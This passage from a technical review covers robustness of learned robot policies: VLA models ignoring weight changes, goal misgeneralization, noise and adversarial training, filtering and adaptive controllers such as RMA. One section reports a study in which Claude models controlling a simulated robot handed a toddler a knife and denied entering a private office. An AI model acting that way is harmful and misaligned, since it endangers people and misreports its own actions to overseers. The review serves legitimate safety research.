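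Visible contents changed the commands of two models, π0-FAST (1.33) and VLA-JEPA (1.15), and both lifted the heavier object faster in all ten tasks.

The success rates fit this pattern. With "full" in the instruction and the added mass, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. However, the new wording alone caused most of the loss, since adding the mass lowered no model's success rate by more than a further 8 percentage points compared with the "empty" instruction. π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score under every wording, but its commands show no sign that it adapted to the weight.

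The comparison tests whether a model anticipates weight more than whether it reacts to it. For π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, Xu kept only runs in which the model had already planned the ten commands by the time the gripper closed. The model couldn't yet have detected the extra load, so any difference in the commands had to come from the words or the image. Using the same lift isn't always a mistake, because one motion may be good enough for a range of weights.

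Xu suggests that the training data are a likely cause. Demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeded, and one way of moving may work for many objects. LIBERO makes the problem worse because it gives every object the same density, 100 kilograms per cubic metre, so an object's mass in training depends only on its size. The models never train on lifting two cartons that look identical but differ in weight. Mass was detectable in the networks' internal activity, but less strongly than properties such as an object's category or material.

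### What does training on the changed conditions restore?

In CoinRun, training on a few levels with misplaced coins greatly reduced the problem. For robot models, the closest comparison is in *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which reports LIBERO-Plus scores for models trained only on the standard tasks and for models also trained on a LIBERO-Plus training set. The paper's own model, Libra-VLA, first chooses a rough direction of movement and then refines it.

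| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Libra-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 56.4 → 92.8 | 68.9 → 94.5 |
| Image noise | 75.8 → 89.3 | 86.3 → 93.7 |
| Reworded instruction | 79.5 → 85.8 | 92.7 → 83.2 |
| Object layout | 74.2 → 77.6 | 77.5 → 75.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31.9 → 30.3 | 48.8 → 41.8 |
| Average of all seven changes | 69.6 → 79.6 | 79.5 → 82.3 |

The extra training restored most of the success lost to new camera views but none of the success lost to new starting poses. This is possibly because a new camera view changes only the picture, while a new starting pose requires the arm to move differently, at least until the hand reaches a familiar position.

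A high score after this training doesn't show that a model follows its instructions, because the rewordings still describe the original task and a model that ignored them could succeed. To learn to follow instructions, such a model would need training scenes in which different instructions call for different actions, just as the CoinRun agents needed misplaced coins.

### From text to a simulated robot

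General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude can also control robots, although their developers didn't build them specifically for that. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study done for the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they responded to a written description of a situation, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

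Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the difference to the models often failing to understand their surroundings. That could explain the knife, since a model that hasn't recognised a toddler may hand over a knife without any change in what it is trying to do. It explains the denials less well, because a model that suspects it entered the office has understood enough to say so.

The comparison shows that good answers about a situation are weak evidence of good behaviour in it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift. A model given a written description already has the details that matter, whereas a model controlling a robot has to identify what is around it and keep track of the effects of its own actions. It could fail at this even in a scene that resembled its training. The researchers also designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures of 30 and 62 aren't estimates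 of how often such failures would happen in real homes or offices.

### A goal or a memorised motion?

A robot arm that picks up soup may not have the "goal" of doing so. It may only have memorised a sequence of movements that ends where the soup happens to be.

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks like an attempt to achieve something, and their formal definition leaves room for this objection. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is a "device", which follows a fixed rule $d$ without any aim:

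$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone observes the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable assuming it pursues a reward than assuming it follows a rule.

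The researchers calculated both probabilities in a small grid. One policy always went to the square where the goal had been in training, and it had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible weights are hard to choose.

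Even without the calculation, the games provide evidence against a memorised sequence of moves. The mazes differed between runs, so the agent had to take different turns each time to reach the same corner. CoinRun is less clear. In one test the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not heading for the wall. "Keep moving right" fits the behaviour better. That could be called a habit as easily as a goal, though the agent still had to adapt it to new obstacles.

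The robot experiments are less conclusive. In LIBERO, the models command displacements of the hand, so a policy that repeated the same commands from a new starting point would make the same motion, shifted by the change in starting point. The table shows what three kinds of policy would do.

| Change | Repeats a motion | Aims for the usual place | Aims for the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand starts 5 cm further left | Gripper closes 5 cm too far left | Gripper closes in the usual place | Gripper closes on the object |
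| Object moves 20 cm | Gripper closes in the usual place | Gripper closes in the usual place | Gripper closes on the object |
| Instruction names a different object | Picks up the usual object | Picks up the usual object | Picks up the newly named object |
| A barrier blocks the usual route | Hits the barrier | Goes round it to the usual place | Goes round it to the object |

Moving the object or naming a different one can show that a policy isn't following its instruction, but not whether it is repeating a memorised motion or pursuing the wrong goal. Telling these apart requires changing the starting point or the route while keeping the object in place.

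When Fei and colleagues changed the robot's starting pose but left the object in place, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. This suggests that π0 was repeating the same commands, since a policy that reliably aimed for the object's usual place should have done better. But π0 might have aimed correctly and lacked the skill to reach the object from an unfamiliar pose. Recording where the gripper closed would help to separate these explanations, because repeated commands would make it miss by about as much as its starting position had moved.

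The motions still depend on the camera images. With both cameras blacked out, success fell nearly to zero. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models kept success rates of 43.0% to 67.3%. A black image is far from the training data, so the drop to near zero may partly reflect a loss of skill, but the three models' results show that the wrist camera alone supplied much of what they needed. They may use the images to select a familiar motion, as the diffusion policy tested by He and colleagues appeared to do, or to correct the hand as it moves. Nudging the object halfway through the reach would help distinguish these two uses, because only a policy that corrects the hand would follow the object.

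Whether an agent has memorised a motion or learned a mistaken aim affects both the danger and the remedy. An agent with a mistaken aim can use its skills to get past an obstacle that would stop a memorised motion. Langosco and colleagues argue that this could make goal misgeneralization more dangerous than incompetence. Demonstrations from more starting positions might fix a memorised motion, but they wouldn't correct a mistaken aim if they all ended at the same object.

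## What does training with noise change, and what does it cost?

Engineers often add random errors to a policy's observations during training to prepare it for imperfect sensors. In behaviour cloning, small errors mainly make the network less sensitive to changes in its inputs. In reinforcement learning, they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, so the policy may learn to act differently even when its readings are exact.

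### A penalty on sharp responses

Suppose a network learns to copy a pilot's action $a$ in state $s$. Training shows it $s + \varepsilon$ instead of $s$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, but leaves the label $a$ unchanged. Unlike noise injected into the pilot's commands, this doesn't move the drone anywhere new. For small noise and a single input, the average squared error is

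$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(s+\varepsilon)-a)^2\big] \approx (\pi(s)-a)^2 + \sigma^2\pi'(s)^2 + \sigma^2(\pi(s)-a)\,\pi''(s)$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises a steep response. The third can be positive or negative, but Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it drops out. After training, $\pi(s)$ differs from the average label for that state only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so the third term averages to order $\sigma^4$. With several inputs, training with noise is therefore approximately the same as minimising

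$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(s)-a\|^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla\pi(s)\|^2\big]$$

on clean inputs. The result assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average label.

For a linear policy the calculation is exact. If a pilot corrects at 2 metres per second for each metre of offset, the recorded offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the training noise one of 0.2, the best linear copy corrects at

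$$2 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.2^2} \approx 1.72$$

metres per second for each metre. This is the best response to a reading with that much noise, but with a perfect sensor it is 14% too weak. If another input carries the same information without noise, the network can rely on that instead, as Malili's robots did when they learned to use the position of the hand.

The approximation fails if the pilot's response is a sudden switch, as in the earlier example of steering left or right at 1 metre per second to avoid a pillar. If flights are spread evenly across the centre line, the policy that best copies the pilot outputs the average label for each noisy reading $o$, which is $2\Phi(o/\sigma) - 1$. This replaces the switch with a gradual slope. If the real sensor is equally noisy, the noise smooths the response twice, once in training and once in use. With noise of 0.1 metres, a drone 0.1 metres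 left of the line then moves left at 0.52 metres per second on average, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained without noise. The policy trained with noise gives less variable commands, but it moves the drone away from the pillar more slowly.

### A different best path

Suppose a robot walks along a cliff and has to choose its distance $d$ from the edge. Each metre of distance costs 1 point because it makes the route longer, and a fall costs 100. With exact readings, the robot should walk as close to the edge as it can. If noisy readings make its true distance at the narrowest point vary around $d$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cost is

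$$d + 100\,\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

For $\sigma = 0.2$ metres, the cost is lowest at $d = 0.65$ metres, where the robot falls about once in 1,750 walks.

Reinforcement learning with noisy readings can teach a robot how far to stay from an edge, because falls reduce the reward. Behaviour cloning with unchanged labels can't teach it this distance. If the demonstrator could see the edge and walked right beside it, the labels still train the robot to walk there, however much noise the engineers add to the readings.

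Unless the robot can tell how noisy its readings are, it keeps its 65-centimetre distance even when the readings are exact, because training has moved its intended path. A test that compares the robot's noisy runs with its clean runs might therefore find only a small difference, although both are well away from the path it would have learned without noise.

Even an optimal policy computed without a neural network can fail when its observations are wrong, so a smoother network would not solve this problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculated the best policy for a small grid exactly, then allowed each position reading to be wrong by one square. The most harmful errors repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A policy that also used its past readings and actions avoided nearly all of the damage.

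### Training against the worst error

Random noise seldom produces the most harmful error. To study that error directly, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each true state $s$ has a set $B(s)$ of permitted readings, such as all positions within 10 centimetres. A function $\nu$, called the adversary, selects one of them, and the policy acts on it:

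$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The next state still depends on the true one, so the definition covers faulty sensors but not gusts or heavier batteries.

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected total reward from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

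Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $V$ leads to the answer. Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process, one fixed policy can be best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that, against the worst errors, there may be no such policy among those that use only the current reading.

For example, suppose a drone starts in the left or right half of a hall and earns a point if its first move is towards the other half. The adversary can report either half as the drone's position, so the reading is useless and the policy can only choose a probability $p$ of going right. It succeeds with probability $p$ from the left and $1-p$ from the right. The best $p$ is 1 from the left and 0 from the right, so no policy is best for both starts. With $p = 0.5$, the policy succeeds half the time from either side, while a deterministic policy always fails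 from at least one.

Zhang and colleagues also limited the damage that the adversary can do to a given policy. The loss of total reward is at most

$$\alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward, while the total reward can never change by more than 200 times that amount. The bound is therefore informative only if the false reading changes the action probabilities by about 1% or less. It gives a reason to make policies less sensitive, but little assurance about a particular robot.

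The training method adds a penalty, or regulariser, based on this bound. For a policy with mean action $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For small errors, this is a worst-case version of Bishop's penalty. Random errors in different inputs partly cancel, but an adversary can choose errors that all push the action in the same direction. If a policy is equally sensitive to $n$ inputs, errors of size $\epsilon$ in all of them can produce a squared change in action $n$ times the average from independent noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$.

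The next table gives average rewards for policies trained with PPO on three simulated robots. "Attacked training" means ordinary PPO with harmful errors added to half of the training steps. Training for the regularised policies used a noisy gradient search to find the maximum in the penalty.

| Robot | Training | Clean | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
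| Hopper | Attacked training | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper | Regularised | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker | Attacked training | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Walker | Regularised | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Attacked training | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid | Regularised | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors of the permitted size did little harm to the ordinary policies, but the strongest attack reduced their reward by about 80%. Simply training on attacked observations left all three robots barely able to do their tasks. The regulariser helped against attacks and, on the humanoid, also raised the reward on clean observations. Because training results vary a lot, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with at least 15 policies per method, and most regularised policies still withstood attacks better.

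### An adversary that learns

Those attacks relied on hand-designed searches for harmful readings. The 2021 study instead trained the adversary. For a fixed policy, choosing false readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false reading, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The adversary needs to observe the true state and the reward, but not the policy's weights. The ordinary cheetah policy scored 7,117 with clean readings and 489 under the strongest earlier attack. Under the learned adversary it scored −660, meaning it ran backwards.

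If the adversary is fixed instead, the policy has to act without access to the true state, but past readings can help it estimate that state. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM, and alternated between training the policy and training the adversary. They trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness. "Worst" is the lowest average reward under six types of attack.

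| Training | Cheetah, clean | Cheetah, worst | Ant, clean | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5,609 | −886 | 5,696 | −513 |
| 2020 regulariser | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Memory and learned adversary | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Memory, learned adversary and a similar regulariser | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory protected the policies only when they had also trained against the adversary. The combination in the last row gave the best protection on both robots and reduced the cheetah's clean reward by 13%, compared with 49% for the 2020 regulariser. This fits the cliff and grid examples, in which a less sensitive network can't replace a better plan. But the results are rewards, so they don't show whether the robots kept to a path.

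### Policies built to respond smoothly

Other methods aim for smooth actions without modelling an adversary. CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) adds two penalties to reinforcement learning, one for changes in action between consecutive steps and one for differences between the actions chosen for a state and for a slightly perturbed copy of it. For small perturbations, the second penalty also discourages actions that change sharply with the state. LipsNet++ builds smoothness into the policy network. A trainable filter removes unwanted frequencies from recent observations, and a penalty on the slope of the following layers limits how strongly they amplify what remains. Young and Pugeault's penalty on diverging futures differs from both methods because it depends on how the whole control loop develops, not only on the slope of the network.

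A gentler response can leave a drone further from its target. In the earlier example of hovering in a steady wind, noise moved the drone's average position from 16 to 30 centimetres from the line. If smoother training halved the gain, noise would add 8 centimetres instead of 14. But the drone would settle 32 centimetres from the line even with clean readings, so its average distance with noise would be 40 centimetres.

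Smoothness also makes quick decisions harder. If full speed is 1 metre per second and the command can change by at most 5 metres per second for each metre of offset, the switch from full speed right to full speed left is spread over 40 centimetres. A drone that approaches a pillar within that band moves aside at less than full speed and might not clear it. Smoothness also doesn't remove the final error from sensor bias, because that error doesn't depend on how strongly the drone corrects its position.

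### Robot models

Many kinds of fault can affect vision-language-action models, so their designers also have to decide which ones to train on. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned π0 on LIBERO tasks with perturbed images and instructions but the original action labels. At each step, a selection rule favours the perturbation that raises the training loss most, but occasionally picks others. The method also trains the model against small worst-case errors in the actions.

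The researchers compared this with training on perturbations chosen at random. These are success rates in per cent:

| Test condition | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Distracting instructions | 79.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| External force | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
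| Average of 17 perturbations | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Training with randomly chosen perturbations improved resistance to image noise but lowered success under other conditions, so average success did not improve. Guo and colleagues suggest the model overfitted to a few easy perturbations. Removing only RobustVLA's rule for selecting perturbations reduced its average success from 76.6% to 69.3%, so selection accounts for some, but not all, of the difference between RobustVLA and training with random perturbations.

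The largest gains were for faults such as dead pixels, which don't change the correct action, so the original labels still fit. Success rose by less than 4 points under external force, which changes where the arm is and was not included in training. On one task with a real arm and 25 demonstrations, success under perturbations was 92.5% for RobustVLA and 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, the gap narrowed to 95.0% against 65.0%, so additional ordinary demonstrations provided part of the benefit.

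A different method with the same name uses reinforcement learning after the initial training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their own *RobustVLA*, add noise to observations and actions while the model practises, and penalise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\|^2,\; G_{\max}\}\big]$$

where the cap $G_{\max}$ stops a few very steep responses from dominating. For a policy with a single Gaussian action of fixed spread, the uncapped penalty is proportional to Bishop's. A second penalty keeps the model's actions from changing too much between updates.

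Their analysis bounds the loss of reward over $H$ steps by a quantity proportional to

$$H L_r L_f^H\Big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i\delta_i + \lambda\epsilon_s + \sigma\sqrt{d}\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the error left by imitation, $\delta_i$ is the change in the policy at update $i$, $\lambda$ is the policy's steepness, $\epsilon_s$ is the size of the observation error, and $\sigma$ is the noise in $d$ action dimensions. $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the reward and the next state can change. The two penalties reduce $\lambda$ and $\delta_i$, but neither changes $L_f$, so if $L_f$ is above 1, the bound still grows exponentially with the number of steps and becomes very loose on long tasks. The researchers report better robustness than earlier methods across several simulated environments.

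### When training without noise works better

Training a policy in the noisy conditions it will be tested in does not always give the best results. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the original game, testing both in the noisy one. Across 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, there were several cases where the agents trained without noise scored higher. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

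The noise changed the probabilities of what happened after each move, and sometimes allowed moves that were impossible in the original game. The agents always saw the true state, so the experiment doesn't test training with noisy sensors. Most of the agents also stored a separate value for each situation and action instead of using a neural network, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the finding extends to deep reinforcement learning.

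The effect must come from how the agents learn, since the best possible policy for a noisy game can't do worse in that game than a policy designed for another. Noise may make it harder to tell a good move from a lucky one. The agents trained without noise tended to do well when both groups had explored nearly the same situations and actions, and worse when their exploration differed. Training without noise may therefore help an agent learn the basics, but it can't teach the agent how to respond to situations that occur only with noise.

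Training against one kind of observation error can also increase sensitivity to another. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents trained with either the 2020 regulariser or another method, RADIAL. In one comparison, brightness shifts of 3.1 to 20 units made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one.

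The 2020 study trained its Atari agents against changes of at most one level in 255 for each pixel. The brightness shifts lie outside that range if they are measured in the same levels. Korkmaz suggests that the attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a brightness change alters its broad pattern, so protection against one may not carry over to the other. This explains the lack of protection better than the ordinary agent's strong performance.

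Korkmaz's results don't all favour ordinary training. In the game BankHeist, blurring the screen removed 98% of the ordinary agent's score but only 0.3% of the score of the agent trained with the 2020 regulariser, where 100% would mean a fall from the agent's clean score to a fixed minimum. Most of the other changes in that comparison severely reduced every agent's score, so they give little evidence about which training is better.

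### Doyle's example

A controller can be optimal for a given kind of noise and still be close to losing stability. John Doyle gave an example in 1978, and Venkataraman and Seiler repeated it with a learned controller in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The system is unstable without control, and its sensor measures only one of its two state variables. Noise affects both the sensor readings and the system's motion. The optimal controller, which minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands, estimates the full state from past readings and responds in proportion to the estimate.

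Suppose the real actuator multiplies every command by a factor $m$, which is 1 in the model. The best controller keeps the loop stable only if $m$ is between 0.9802 and 1.0007. An actuator 0.1% stronger than the model assumed would make the system unstable, even if the noise was exactly as expected.

Venkataraman and Seiler imitated model-free reinforcement learning by trying 100,000 random settings of a simple policy with memory and keeping the one with the lowest cost. Its cost was 8% above the minimum, and its stable range was still only 0.9626 to 1.0059. They also tested a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which is stable without control, and some of its learned controllers had very small margins too.

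In Doyle's example, adding more random disturbance to the motion during training makes the controller's robustness margins smaller. A likely reason is that stronger disturbances favor faster corrections, which depend more on an accurate model. The disturbance comes from outside the control loop, while an error in actuator strength changes how the system responds to the controller's commands.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the fault itself, multiplying the commands in each training run by a random factor between $1-b$ and $1+b$, with $b$ up to 0.5. Larger values of $b$ gave wider margins but worse performance under the original conditions. Lowering the reward for suppressing disturbances also widened the margins, but they warn that this is harder to get right in complex systems.

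### Choosing the noise

A designer must first choose which errors to include in training. Noise drawn anew at each step can represent a jittery sensor, an offset drawn once per run a bias, and a random actuator strength a model error. If an error changes the right action, a policy trained on the original labels learns the wrong response, so the designer needs new labels or a reward. Testing on faults left out of training, such as the brightness shifts in Korkmaz's study, can show whether protecting the policy against one fault has made it weaker against others.

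Training for too little noise can do much more harm than training for too much. In the cliff example, a robot trained for a spread of 0.4 metres walks 1.21 metres from the edge. If the true spread is 0.2 metres, its expected loss is 1.21 points instead of the best possible 0.71. A robot trained for 0.2 metres but used with 0.4 falls on 5% of walks, and its expected loss is 5.8 points instead of 1.3.

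How much clean performance is worth giving up depends on how often faults occur. If a share $q$ of the cheetah's runs were under the worst attack and the rest were clean, the ordinary policy would average $7{,}117 - 7{,}777q$. The policy with memory, a learned adversary and a regulariser would average $6{,}157 - 1{,}351q$, so it would do better than the ordinary policy only if $q$ were above about 15%. The policy with only the 2020 regulariser would do better than the ordinary policy only if $q$ were above 49%.

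These thresholds assume worst-case errors. With random errors of the same permitted size, the ordinary cheetah policy still scored 5,486, while the policy with the 2020 regulariser scored 3,619. A designer who expected only random errors would have done better with ordinary training here. But the score reflects only lost running speed. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, protection would be worthwhile at a much smaller $q$.

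## Can a deployed policy notice the change and adapt?

A policy with fixed weights and no memory always responds to the same reading in the same way. If a drone's position sensor has been 20 centimetres off for an hour, the drone still steers as it did in the first second. The closed loop corrects some of its errors, but the policy does not learn from them. Adapting requires something that carries information from one step to the next, such as a filter, a memory inside the policy or weights that keep changing. A separate monitor can also check for problems and hand control to a backup.

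### Filtering

Averaging recent readings, as in the earlier example of the drone in the wind, reduces noise but adds a lag. The mean of $n$ independent readings has $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the noise of one, so averaging 16 readings cuts noise of 20 centimetres to 5, but a bias of 20 centimetres does not change.

A Kalman filter reduces this lag with a model of the drone. It predicts where the last command should have taken the drone, then moves the prediction $\hat{x}^-$ part of the way towards the new reading $z$:

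$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ is the variance of the reading's error. If the standard deviations are 10 and 20 centimetres respectively, the gain $K$ is 0.2. The estimate then moves a fifth of the way from the prediction toward the reading, and the standard deviation of its error falls from 10 to about 9 centimetres.

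In one important case, engineers can design the filter and the controller separately and still get the best possible result. The system must be linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic, for example the sum of $x^2 + \rho u^2$ over time for a state $x$ and a command $u$. The best controller then treats the Kalman estimate as if it were the true state. This is the separation principle. To see why it holds, write the state as the estimate plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so

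$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}^2] + \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

In a linear system, a command shifts the state and the estimate by the same amount, so it does not change $e$. The second term therefore does not depend on the commands, and the controller only has to deal with the first.

The principle does not hold in general. The robot on the cliff path should keep its distance from the edge when its position is uncertain, but a controller designed for exact positions would steer it right beside the edge, whichever filter estimated the position. Actions can also affect how much information the sensors provide. A drone may need to turn its camera towards a pillar to locate it, but a controller designed for known positions would not turn the camera to gain information. Even when designing the filter and controller separately is optimal, the result can be as fragile as the controller in Doyle's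 example.

### A drone that flew better with noise

In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) tested filters on learned policies that fly a small drone round obstacles to a target. They trained one policy without noise and another with fresh position noise of 0.1 metres.

In simulation, the first policy succeeded in about 60% of flights with exact readings and almost none with 2 metres of noise. With a filter, it still succeeded in about 30% of flights with 3 metres of noise. The second policy, with a filter, succeeded in close to 70% of flights across the whole range of noise. Filters did not help either policy when the error was a constant bias.

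The researchers then flew a real drone five times in each condition:

| Error in measured position | Successes, trained without noise | Successes, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 m | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise of 0.1 m, with a filter | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Bias of 0.15 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Bias of 0.15 m and noise of 0.8 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Bias of 0.15 m and noise of 1.3 m | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

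Adding noise to a biased reading turned failure into success, probably because of how the test counts success. A bias of 15 centimetres along both axes puts the false target 21 centimetres from the real one, outside the 10-centimetre circle that counts as arrival. Without noise the drone would settle at the false target, but with noise it wanders and may touch the circle. If so, the noise didn't correct the bias, and it would be little help to a drone that had to hover at its target. The right amount of noise may also depend on the size of the bias, which the drone doesn't know.

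### What a history can reveal

A policy with memory can compare its past commands with their results. Suppose a drone's position changes by $m a_t$ when it receives the command $a_t$, where $m$ is the strength of its motors, and its sensor has a constant bias $b$, so that $o_t = x_t + b$. Then

$$o_{t+1} = o_t + m a_t$$

The bias cancels out, so if a command to move 10 centimetres changes the reading by 8, the policy can infer that $m$ is 0.8. But it can't infer the bias this way, just as Malili's robots couldn't detect theirs until the gripper touched something. Finding the bias requires a second source of information, such as a landmark or contact with a wall.

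Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this kind of inference on a 12-kilogram robot dog. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, the researchers first trained a walking policy that received the true conditions $e_t$, 17 numbers that include the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder $\mu$ compressed them into eight numbers $z_t$:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

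A real robot can't measure most of these conditions directly, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. As in DAgger, they collected this network's training data while its imperfect estimates were guiding the robot. On the real robot, both networks' weights stay fixed, and the second network updates its estimate ten times a second.

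These are the success rates in simulation:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Trained across all conditions, with no estimate of them | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical conditions themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

Estimating the physical conditions worked worse than estimating the eight numbers. Different combinations of conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so it may be impossible to tell from the history which combination is present, but the policy only needs enough information to choose the right action.

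Adaptation also helped the real robot keep its gait. When it stepped onto an oily sheet, the estimate changed within the run, the knee torque rose, and its steps roughly regained their earlier rhythm. With adaptation switched off and loads above 8 kilograms, the robot rarely fell but failed its task because it didn't move forward.

### When touch corrects sight

Contact with the ground can supply the missing second source of information. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller combines a terrain map from cameras or laser sensors with the robot's sense of its own joints and movement. The map is often wrong. Tall grass looks solid, and a reflective floor can appear as a trench.

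The controller's memory produces an internal summary $b'_t$ of recent readings. From that summary, a small network computes a gate $\alpha_t$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiplies the terrain features $l_t$ one by one:

$$b_t = g(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l_t$$

Where the gate is near 0, that terrain feature has almost no direct effect on the action. The controller learned when to close the gate, without a hand-written rule, by copying a teacher policy that had exact information while the controller's own map contained errors. The map was of normal quality in 60% of training runs, had large offsets in 30%, and was too noisy to be useful in 10%.

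In one test, the researchers covered the sensors and sent the robot up and down two steps. It bumped into the first step, raised its estimate of the ground height and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. When it stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, it lowered its height estimate after contact and kept the correction after lifting the foot. The robot also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling.

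The terrain map still helped, since a robot that relies on touch has to hit an obstacle before it can respond. With the map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while an earlier controller without one began to fail at 20 centimetres.

### Outside the trained range

Both controllers had trained on varied conditions, so much of their adaptation consisted of recognising conditions the same as or close to those they had trained on. In the RMA simulations, the test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges. Loads went up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, and motor strength went up to 1.22 times normal instead of 1.10. The conditions also changed more often in testing, about every 100 steps instead of every 250.

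The real robot faced conditions further from its training, with mixed results. It carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate and walked across a mattress in all five trials, although it had never trained on soft ground. It succeeded in 70% of trials on hiking-trail stairs and 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

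Miki and colleagues describe a more predictable failure at cliff edges, where the sensors can't detect the ground below. The policy fills the gap with a continuous surface, so the robot might step off, and touch would reveal the mistake too late. The robot also can't free a leg from a narrow hole. Estimating the conditions doesn't help there, because getting free takes movements very different from walking that the policy never learned.

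### Learning during use

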